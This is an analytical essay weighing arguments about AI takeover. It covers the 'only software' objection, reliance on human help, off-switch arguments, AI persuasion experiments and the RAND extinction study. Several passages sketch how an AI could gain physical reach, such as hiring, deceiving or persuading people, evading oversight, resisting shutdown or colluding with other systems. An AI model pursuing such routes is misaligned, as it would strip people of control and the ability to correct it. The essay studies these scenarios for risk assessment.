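# Analogy and Speculation in Arguments about AI Takeover

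## The dispute over whether AI could take over, and what "could" means

An AI takeover is an event, fast or slow, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot reverse. Computer scientists, philosophers and policy researchers disagree about whether any AI system could cause one. In ordinary conversation, the disagreement often involves three remarks. The first is that AI is only software and cannot touch anything. The second is a reply that something more capable than people may find a way to take over that nobody has thought of. The third is that people were also sure about earlier technologies, and some of those people were badly wrong.

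The remark about software is a claim that a takeover cannot happen, which is much stronger than doubting that it will. Anyone who makes it has to assume that software has no way of producing large physical effects and that a takeover would require them. If "may" only means that nothing rules it out, the answer about unforeseen ways is modest and hardly anyone could object to it. But people normally offer it as a reason to worry, and they then need to explain why greater capability would help with this task in particular and why whatever the system found would be enough. The appeal to earlier technologies is an argument by analogy. People who make it have to hold that today's doubters are making the same kind of mistake as the earlier ones, and they have to account for all the occasions on which people were sure that something could not happen and it didn't.

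### What counts as a takeover

The philosopher Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025) describes takeover in similar terms, as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. Irreversibility separates this from lesser harms. An AI system that empties bank accounts or blacks out a city does grave harm, but if people can stop it and repair the damage, they have kept control. The threshold for takeover is high. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses one premise for AI systems whose power-seeking causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, and a separate premise for that power-seeking growing until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

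Extinction is a further question again. People might live on after a takeover, even comfortably. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count permanent disempowerment as an outcome of its own, compatible with survival and material prosperity, and they ask for additional evidence before anyone moves from there to extinction, because human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the same separation into a formula. Its clock starts at the moment of takeover, and m(t) stands for the hazard of extinction at time t after that. The probability that humanity is still alive at time t is then

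M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

An AI takeover would not by itself determine humanity's chance of survival. If the yearly risk of extinction under AI control were 1%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of surviving the first century would be about 37%, compared with 100% if the risk were zero. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if people used AI tools to make weapons.

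Writers on AI takeover use terms differently, which causes some spurious disagreement. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy and loss of control, and count only the first three as humanity failing to survive. Under their "loss of control", AI systems hold political power but may leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives. This would still be a takeover if people could not undo it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues prefer to reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Two people who expect much the same future can therefore give very different probabilities of "existential catastrophe".

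Policy documents mostly use the term "loss of control", which has yet another meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) words the second condition as "no clear path to regaining control". Both definitions are broader than takeover because they include systems that operate outside anyone's control without taking power over people. The first also includes cases where people regain control, if doing so is extremely costly.

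A takeover can be fast or slow. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open, decisive takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking) with a slow build-up of AI-induced damage to economies and political structures, until some trigger brings irreversible collapse. The slow version is a takeover if AI systems end up with the control that people have lost, but not if everything falls apart and no one gains control.

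### Three factors, and the one in dispute

For a takeover that some AI system attempts, the probability splits into three factors:

P(takeover) = P(capable systems exist) × P(they try, given that they exist) × P(they succeed, given that they try).

A gradual slide into dependence that no system aims at needs separate treatment. For attempted takeovers, the literature commonly separates the reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power from the reasons for thinking that they might obtain it, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini do in *Artificial Intelligence*. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, which fall into the same groups: (1) people will be able to build the relevant systems; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed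 systems will seek power on a damaging scale; (5) this power-seeking will grow into permanent human disempowerment; and (6) that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

Because the factors multiply, the whole product is zero if any one of them is zero. People who say "It is only software" are arguing that the success factor is zero, because even the cleverest and most determined system imaginable would fail without hands. Other familiar doubts concern different factors. Someone who thinks that machines will never be that clever is talking about capability. When Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told a newspaper in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, she was talking about whether it would try. Refuting the claim about software would not answer either of these doubts.

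Whether a capable AI would succeed in taking over depends partly on what "capable" means. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) includes the premise that AI that is capable of disempowering humanity, and tries to by 2100, will have done so by then. If "capable" already means able to disempower humanity, the premise is true more or less by definition, and the real dispute is whether such systems will exist. Carlsmith avoids this problem by defining capability in terms of tasks. His systems outperform the best humans at some set of activities that confer power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy. This definition leaves open whether such a system would win, and Carlsmith says that he does not regard its success as "a foregone conclusion".

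The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the question slightly differently, into capabilities, a harmful propensity, and an enabling deployment environment. The deployment environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. Most of this affects whether a takeover attempt would succeed, and much of it is under human control, so the chance of success depends partly on decisions that people have yet to make.

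### Possible, plausible, probable

"Could" can mean that something is possible, plausible or probable, and these claims differ greatly in strength. Suppose a traveller needs a particular morning train. To call its cancellation possible, the traveller needs to know only that operators sometimes cancel trains and that nothing known about this one rules it out. Cancellation becomes plausible if the forecast is for a gale and the line runs under old trees, because there is then some evidence for each step from wind to fallen branch to blocked track. To call cancellation probable, the traveller needs evidence of how likely it is compared with the train running, for example that the operator cancelled seven of the last ten trains in similar gales.

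A plausible event can still be improbable. If a chain has six independent steps, each with an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has only about a 26% chance of holding. Other chains leading to the same result would add to the total. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that evidence for one step of an AI pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. An event can also be probable without a known mechanism. For example, a driver may know that the car fails to start on most frosty mornings without knowing why.

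This is why the two replies to the sceptic need different support. At its most ambitious, an appeal to past errors of confidence tries to establish a probability without a mechanism, much as a driver knows that a car works without knowing how. The argument that a more capable system may find an unforeseen way to take over has no record of takeovers to count and, because the way is unforeseen, no chain of steps to inspect. It needs other evidence, presumably about what greater capability has done in other settings.

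### What one counterexample can do

A single genuine counterexample, however odd or rare, disproves a claim that something is impossible. "Nobody can get into this building without a key" is false as soon as one person gets in without one. But the counterexample shows only that the probability is above zero, which could mean one in ten or one in ten million. If a sceptic then retreats from "AI takeover cannot happen" to "it probably won't", the counterexample does not refute the weaker claim.

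The counterexample also has to fit the claim. One program that moves one physical object refutes "software cannot touch anything", but not "software cannot gain irreversible control over human affairs". A counterexample to the second claim would be an actual takeover, which would come too late to be useful. Before then, critics can rebut the reasons people give for the claim. The claim may still be true if one of those reasons fails, so each remaining reason has to be assessed separately.

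The same logic applies to overconfidence on the other side. One realistic way for a takeover attempt to fail is enough to refute the claim that a system that tried would certainly succeed, but it does not show that failure is likely.

An argument is speculative if at least one of its essential premises is about a future system or event and has little direct evidence behind it. Its conclusion may still be true. Mitchell, in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". But being speculative doesn't make the claim unlikely, because thin evidence about future systems also makes it hard to deny the claim confidently. Her own expectation about what a superintelligence would care for is speculative in the same sense. Cappelen and colleagues argue more generally that stories in which humanity survives may rest on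 premises as untested as those in stories in which it does not. Whether a mere possibility gives anyone a reason to act is a separate question, with its own tests.

To argue from analogy is to infer that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. The familiar case is called the source and the unfamiliar case the target. In a well-known example, the source is the relationship between humans and chimpanzees. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines might come to control the fate of humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. An analogy's strength depends on whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion.

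### Who holds which position

The strongest claim on the worried side is that takeover or something worse will happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will lose control of artificial superintelligence once somebody develops it, and that this will lead to extinction, the end of civilisation or at least permanent disempowerment. The paper cites the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Roman Yampolskiy, among others, but the statements it takes from them are about what "may" or "could" happen, not what "will". Bengio's is that rogue AI "may be dangerous" for all of humanity, and Yampolskiy's is that a superintelligence not built to respect human values could cause a catastrophe.

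Others argue only that the probability is substantial. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that all six of his premises were true, which would mean an existential catastrophe by 2070. He raised the estimate to more than 10% the following year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds reasonable arguments that takeover is the default outcome without a concerted effort to prevent it. It also reports that leading experts see the risk as substantial, though only some do. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both eminent in the field, assess the risks so differently that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong.

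The sceptics' best-known statements are a little older, and few of them rest only on the idea that software cannot act. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised people simply not to build an all-powerful doomsday computer. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice what was happening and switch the machines off, but by 2023 he was voicing concern about existential risk, mainly from malicious use. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips and so have reason to preserve them. They also argued that a takeover would require a fully automated economy, which they considered a long way off. They accepted that a system with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, so their position is closer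 to saying that AI could not take over unless people gave it the means than to saying that it could not take over at all.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes a disagreement among experts but does not resolve it. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. Only the second reason concerns whether a takeover attempt would succeed. The report traces the disagreement to differing expectations about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. It found that the systems available in early 2026 showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. It also found that the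 length of task AI agents can complete on their own had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, so its assessment of those systems may not hold for later ones.

Others think the evidence does not justify confidence in either direction. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separately examined the evidence for several claims close to Carlsmith's premises. She concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people intend) poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still quotes this conclusion.

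## The claim that software cannot affect the physical world

People who say that AI is only software may be making any of three claims. The no-body claim is that something without a body cannot have physical effects at all. The refusal claim is that software can act on the world only through people, who can refuse to help. The off-switch claim is that people can always switch the software off, whatever it does. Each would put the chance of a successful takeover at or near zero, but for a different reason, and it is easy to slide from one to another in the middle of an argument.

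### Having no body

The claim that software cannot affect the physical world assumes that an AI system has no body and that only things with bodies can have physical effects. The second assumption is false. Software runs as a physical process inside a machine, and people connect such machines to motors, valves and doors. The software in a digital thermostat, for example, switches the heating on and off.

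Published sceptics rarely claim outright that software cannot affect the physical world. The nearest serious version comes from Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. In a 2023 interview, *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*, he said he did not expect AI to kill everyone because the physical world is very complicated and there were not enough robots and other mechanisms for an intelligence on the internet to have big effects on it. He thought software had few ways to affect the physical world, but he named some, including nuclear missiles on the internet and a virus that someone makes with AI's help. His answer was to regulate biology laboratories and to be very careful with missiles, precautions that would be unnecessary if software could not affect anything.

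Lee's main example also counts against the no-body claim. In 2015, Russian hackers shut down part of Ukraine's electrical grid. Engineers bypassed the computers and restored power within hours, which Lee reasonably takes to show how robust the physical world is. But the hackers still caused a blackout by attacking computers, without physically touching the grid. Because people planned the attack, it isn't evidence of what an AI system could plan.

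A different argument about bodies is sometimes mistaken for this one. Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that computers could not acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, childhood or cultural practice. Dreyfus's argument was about how intelligent a machine could become. If he was right, highly capable AI may never exist, but a less capable system could still open a valve.

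Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a better objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. The book defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and the reviewer objects that this merges understanding with acting. Under that definition, a sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world automatically, and nobody has to show how. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a given system can affect the physical world. That depends on what people have connected the system to, which can only be determined by checking.

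In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online page that accompanies the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. A boss in a cell cannot touch anyone outside, but if he sends an order and someone outside carries it out, he has had a physical effect using only words. The boss does have a body, but he needs it only to speak or write, and AI systems can produce speech and writing too. One real case of this kind is enough to refute the claim that software cannot affect the physical world because it has no body.

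How much anyone could achieve in this way is a separate question. A jailed boss normally built his organisation while he was free. His followers know him, some expect to see him again, and other people fear what those followers might do. An AI system that has just started running has no followers or reputation, so it has to find any people it needs and give them a reason to help.

### Acting through people, who can refuse

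The refusal claim needs more than the obvious fact that people can say no. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Software has physical effects only through what people do.
2. People would recognise a request that helped an AI system to take over.
3. Enough of them would refuse.

The economist and blogger Noah Smith used to hold a version of this view. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he recalls arguing three years earlier that large language models, the text-trained systems behind products like ChatGPT, could only talk to people. He reasoned that they could therefore destroy humanity only by convincing people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching them how. Smith still thinks this was right about the chatbots of early 2023, but he had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and that models would learn to write it and to carry out whole tasks without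 a person directing each step. He still believes that robotics is rudimentary and that AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years.

The first premise is false as stated. In the same 2023 interview, Lee described driverless taxis serving about 180 square miles of Phoenix. On each trip, software moves more than a tonne of metal through traffic. People do build, clean and repair the taxis, so a sceptic can still say that software needs human help at some point. That is true at present, but it gives people much less opportunity to refuse, since a mechanic who services a taxi has no say in where it goes afterwards.

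More general robots have been slower to arrive. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, reported that embodied AI, AI that operates a physical machine, was developing more gradually than chatbots despite considerable investment. A robot needs spatial reasoning and dexterity, which a model does not automatically gain by learning facts from text. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software now limits robots more than hardware does, and that training the software in simulation has brought impressive gains. If they are right, the shortage that Lee relied on could ease quickly, since better software might make existing machines more useful. But they give no measurements, and Sexton's assessment is from May 2025, so neither source is enough for a firm conclusion about robots.

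Software could also affect the physical world through laboratories and factories, many of which accept orders from customers they never meet. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI system that has no body but can order materials, direct experiments, and control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. His description is some guide to what developers expect, but it is not evidence that such a system exists. Smith reports that biology laboratories are becoming more automated. He also cites a test of troubleshooting in laboratory work, on which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. These results are striking for models that are now more than a year old, but the test covered only questions about experiments,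 not carrying them out. On this evidence, the models could affect laboratory work by advising the people who do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI system might get human help: it could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or just ask. Payment is the most ordinary of these. Many people earn money in jobs they do entirely online, and they could use it to hire somebody in a city they have never visited. The person they hire may know nothing about them except that they paid. An AI system that can do the same remote work and has access to an account could hire people in the same way, even though it has no body.

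Documented cases of AI systems bringing people together are less impressive. Yudkowsky and Soares mention two. In one, language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, a model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Nobody was trying to gather a crowd, and people came because they believed a false announcement. That matters for the second premise, because people can refuse a request only if they understand what it is for. But both outings were harmless, so nobody had a reason to refuse.

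**Persuasion.** There is much better evidence on whether AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments whose plans the researchers registered before collecting any data. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and ran from October 2025 to May 2026.

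In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic, and the effects below are differences from that group.

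| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average improved by only one point, which could have been chance, and the AI models still beat them by 4.1 points.

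The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

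In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI model increased it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

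These results count against the view that people will naturally resist a machine's arguments, but they don't show that people would help with a takeover. Participants had chosen to take part in paid surveys, and the AI model persuaded them to give part of a small windfall to a respectable charity. People might respond very differently to a request to break the law or do something that looked dangerous. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable. An AI system that needed lasting support would have to keep persuading people, but fading would matter less if it only needed someone to run a single errand soon after the conversation.

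Participants' trouble spotting false claims probably weakens the refusal claim more than the AI models' lead over the debaters does, because refusal is a useful safeguard only when people can tell what they are being drawn into.

The prison comparison is less helpful to its proponents here, because a boss's followers do much more serious things than give away a few pence, partly out of loyalty, fear and a shared past. The persuasion experiments show nothing of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that hints at something like loyalty. When OpenAI turned off its GPT-4o model, so many users demanded it back that several of the company's researchers were surprised. The model's flattery of its users was habitual, not an attempt to gather supporters. But these users were demanding the return of a product, which is much less than taking orders from it.

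In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about them, and so should also worry about a large number of AI systems without bodies. In one way, this is closer to the AI case than comparisons that depend on loyal followers, because the people on the other planet start with no organisation on Earth. But nobody has ever observed such a planet, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how often the attackers would win. It is mainly useful for showing that numbers and skill might make up for having no friends at the start.

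The refusal claim is therefore weakened but not refuted. Software does not always need a person to act for it, and people often don't know whom or what they are helping. But nobody has shown that an AI system could get large numbers of people to do things they had strong reasons to refuse. Misleading one person about one errand is much easier than keeping thousands of people at work for years without any of them asking what the work is for.

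### Switching it off

A sceptic who makes the off-switch claim can accept that software could do physical damage, and even that people might help it. The claim is that people could always stop it before they lost control for good. This requires somebody to notice the problem in time and to have both the means and the authority to stop the system. They must also be able to live without the system or replace it. Because the claim includes the word "always", these conditions must hold every time, including for systems that nobody has built yet.

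Eric Schmidt's question in 2016 was an early version of this argument. Lee's Ukrainian example is stronger because people actually did something similar. The blackout was obvious, the engineers could bypass the computers, and the grid could run without them. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lee's newsletter, adds a more modern reason for confidence: people facing a rogue AI system could use other AI systems against it. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best AI. The reviewer expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly ahead of the smartest people, and rival companies to have similar systems within months.

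That expectation is reasonable, but it is a forecast that assumes the other systems would be willing to help. Smith makes the same argument about fragmentation. He thinks people could probably call in another AI to repair what a rogue one had damaged, but he does not rule out that the systems would collude or that the rogue one would keep the others out.

Fjelland, a retired professor at the University of Bergen, provides the most interesting challenge to the off-switch claim, partly because he has such a low opinion of machines. His paper responds to *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, which argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, is mathematically impossible. According to the book, engineers would need a complete mathematical model of the system they wanted to imitate, and nobody can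 make such a model of anything as complex as a brain. Fjelland accepts this argument but rejects the conclusion that machines will never rule, because he doubts that ruling takes general intelligence, and he points to the politicians of the past decade in support.

He says the word "rule" should not be taken literally. He is concerned about what he calls the degeneration effect, in which people lose skills they no longer practise and come to trust machines so completely that they ignore clear signs of danger. He does not expect a revolt like the one in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot".

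He takes two examples from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*. In 1995, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its satellite navigation antenna slipped out of position. The ship drifted off course for about thirty hours before it ran onto a sandbar. The crew could have navigated by other means but trusted the equipment, and one officer who failed to spot an important buoy did not report it. The other example is a flight from Newark to Buffalo on which the autopilot disengaged, as designed, when the plane began to lose lift. The captain took over quickly but could not do the autopilot's job. He pulled the control lever towards him when he should have pushed it away, and all forty-nine people on board died.

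We can't infer from two accidents chosen to illustrate a point how common such failures are, or whether automation has made ships and planes safer overall. They do show that a working off switch can fail to prevent a disaster. Smith also cites experimental evidence on the loss of skill, from a randomised trial by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI assistance. The assisted group scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts they had used minutes before. The trial measured how well people picked up a new skill, so it can't show that experienced programmers forget old ones. But if fewer people learn to program well, there will eventually be fewer experts. Smith gives the example of farm machinery, nearly all of which, he says, runs on software in rich countries, and AI will soon write that software. If it stopped working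 ten years from now, there might not be enough human programmers to repair it.

Dependence of this kind is not yet takeover, since people depend on the electrical grid without being governed by it. Fjelland's argument has a gap here. Part of his case is that many leading figures in Silicon Valley regard technological progress as inevitable, which may explain why they would be reluctant to stop it but not how machines would end up in charge. For dependence to become takeover, AI systems would also have to be making the decisions that matter, and people would have to be unable to take those decisions back. He does show that switching a system off can become more disruptive even if the machine is neither clever nor hostile. Each step toward dependence may be sensible at the time. For example, a company might automate a task because the software does it better, then find a few years later that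 nobody there remembers how to do it by hand.

None of these cases involves people who tried to switch off an AI system and failed. The claim that people can switch off a system therefore still holds if they notice the problem in time, have the means to stop the system and can manage without it. The claim that they always can is a prediction about systems and institutions that do not exist yet, and the evidence does not support it. Whether it turns out to be true will depend partly on whether operators pay to keep manual controls working and to train staff who may never need to use them. The engineers in Ukraine could restore the power within hours because the grid could still be run without the computers and they knew how to do it.

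## The claim that AI's physical reach falls short of takeover

A sceptic can accept that software drives taxis and hires strangers and still doubt that such effects would ever add up to a takeover. Billions of people live in nearly every climate on Earth, and they adapt when things go wrong. New machines take years to develop, and factories need raw materials that must be mined and shipped. On this view, AI systems could do a great deal of harm, but these obstacles would prevent a takeover.

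Supporters of this view need to show only that the gap between what AI could do and what a takeover would require is too wide for intelligence to close. One surprising physical effect would not refute that.

### The RAND study

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

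One good scenario would refute that hypothesis, so the team tried to construct one. They worked out how an AI system might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people commonly regard as existential risks. They did not ask whether an AI system would want to do so. The scenario had to end in the death of every human, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count.

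They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

The team was less sure about pathogens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether they were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In both accounts, the main obstacle to extinction is that some people would survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to reach them too.

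The team thought that people could survive ordinary global warming, even if AI accelerated it, by moving as far as the poles. But they called the deliberate mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis. They could not say clearly what AI would contribute to it.

The study therefore supports the sceptic less than its reputation suggests. In Vermeer's summary, extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but is not out of the question. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would not refute it, because the threat would not be conclusive.

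From the three cases the team drew up a list of what an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice in time;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI system lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

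The first requirement is about whether a system would try. The fourth is probably the most demanding, since the power stations and data centres that AI systems run on would almost certainly stop working if most people died. But it is a requirement for extinction, not for control. An AI system seeking control could leave people at work in the power stations. It would then have to stop those workers from using their position against it, for example by going on strike, which the list does not mention.

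Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) gives a more recent list of what AI would have to get much better at before doomsday became possible: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Only access to real-world systems directly concerns physical reach. The others would mostly help a system avoid detection and interference while it used whatever reach it had. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so these abilities are not purely hypothetical, even if they fall well short of what a takeover would need.

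### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory answered RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that RAND asked how an AI system could kill everyone directly, when those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. They show enough strength, and disable enough of their opponents' ability to resist, that the rest give in. The Observatory argues that an AI system that had taken power this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to.

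If AI did take control first, many of RAND's obstacles would shrink. Isolated communities are a serious difficulty for an attacker who must finish before anyone reacts, but they would be much less of a problem for a ruler who could return fifty years later. Concealment would also matter less once nobody was able to resist.

The Observatory's historical example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. The figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting before the bombing. More importantly, the bombers belonged to an army that was already inside the country and could plainly destroy other cities. An AI system would need some equally convincing means of force, or a substitute for it, before anyone surrendered to it. The occupation also ended after five years, when Allied armies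 drove the Germans out. The example therefore shows that a small number of deaths can be enough to gain control of a country, but not that such control is permanent. People facing a worldwide takeover would be worse off than the Dutch because they would have no allies abroad to wait for, but the AI system would have to subdue everyone, which Germany never did.

One reader objected in the comments that the Observatory was moving the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. The objection is a reasonable defence of RAND's answer to its own question. But it doesn't help a sceptic who wants to use the study as evidence against AI takeover, since the study did not test whether an AI system could gain control.

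The Observatory doesn't test it either. It suggests that an AI system might manipulate people through social and traditional media until they no longer wanted to resist, or steal money from banks and hire people to do whatever it needed. The Observatory admits that this is speculative. The experiments on persuasion and the evidence on hired help make each of these steps somewhat more believable, but nobody has shown that together they could give an AI lasting control of even one country.

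### Inventions and experiments

Another version of the sceptical argument is about time. *Contra EY*, a June 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, replies to a scenario sketched by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI system designs a radically new technology, gets unsuspecting people to make the first parts, and wins before anybody realises there is a conflict. According to the post, Yudkowsky tacitly assumed that the system could get all this right without trial and error.

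The post argues that an AI system would need machines that do not yet exist to operate without people. By its reasoning, nobody can develop fundamentally new machines by thought alone, because physical things behave in ways that designers fail to predict, and only experiments reveal the mistakes. People would have to carry out these experiments until the machines exist, so the system would depend on people for as long as the experiments take, which the post estimates at 30 years or more.

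A little arithmetic shows what greater intelligence would and would not change. Suppose that an invention takes C years of thinking and n rounds of experiment, each lasting r years. For a system that thinks s times as fast as people do, the total time is

T = C/s + n × r.

Suppose a project takes human researchers ten years, with six years of thinking and eight six-month rounds of experiments. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast would still need just over four years, because cells would grow and metals corrode no faster. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another three weeks. But a better thinker might also learn more from each round. If it needed only four rounds, the total would fall to about two years. The argument therefore depends on the number of rounds staying large however good the thinking is.

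The post bases its estimate of 30 years on how long fundamentally new technologies have taken in the past. It counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to the mass-produced aeroplane, 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb. Engineers have sometimes worked much faster, as when Lockheed designed and built a new fighter plane in 143 days during the Second World War, but they were building on decades of earlier work.

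These intervals are a poor guide to how long experiments have to take. One commenter pointed out that nobody was trying hard to make some of the inventions during much of the time counted, and that it would be better to measure from when people began working on them deliberately. The atomic bomb, for example, was first tested in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The figure for aeroplanes is too long, since factories were already building tens of thousands of them during the First World War. The 30-year figure therefore looks more like a guess than a measurement, though none of this brings the time down to days or weeks.

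**Simulation.** An AI system could shorten the process if it could predict the results of experiments. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could do this without an impossibly large computer, but in 2020 AlphaFold 2 did it well for many proteins. *Contra EY* replies that the program gave only one stable shape for each protein and could not handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that attach to them. That reply is now out of date, because AlphaFold 3, announced in 2024, makes predictions about both. But AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. An AI system could not save experiments in this way for a technology on which nobody had yet experimented.

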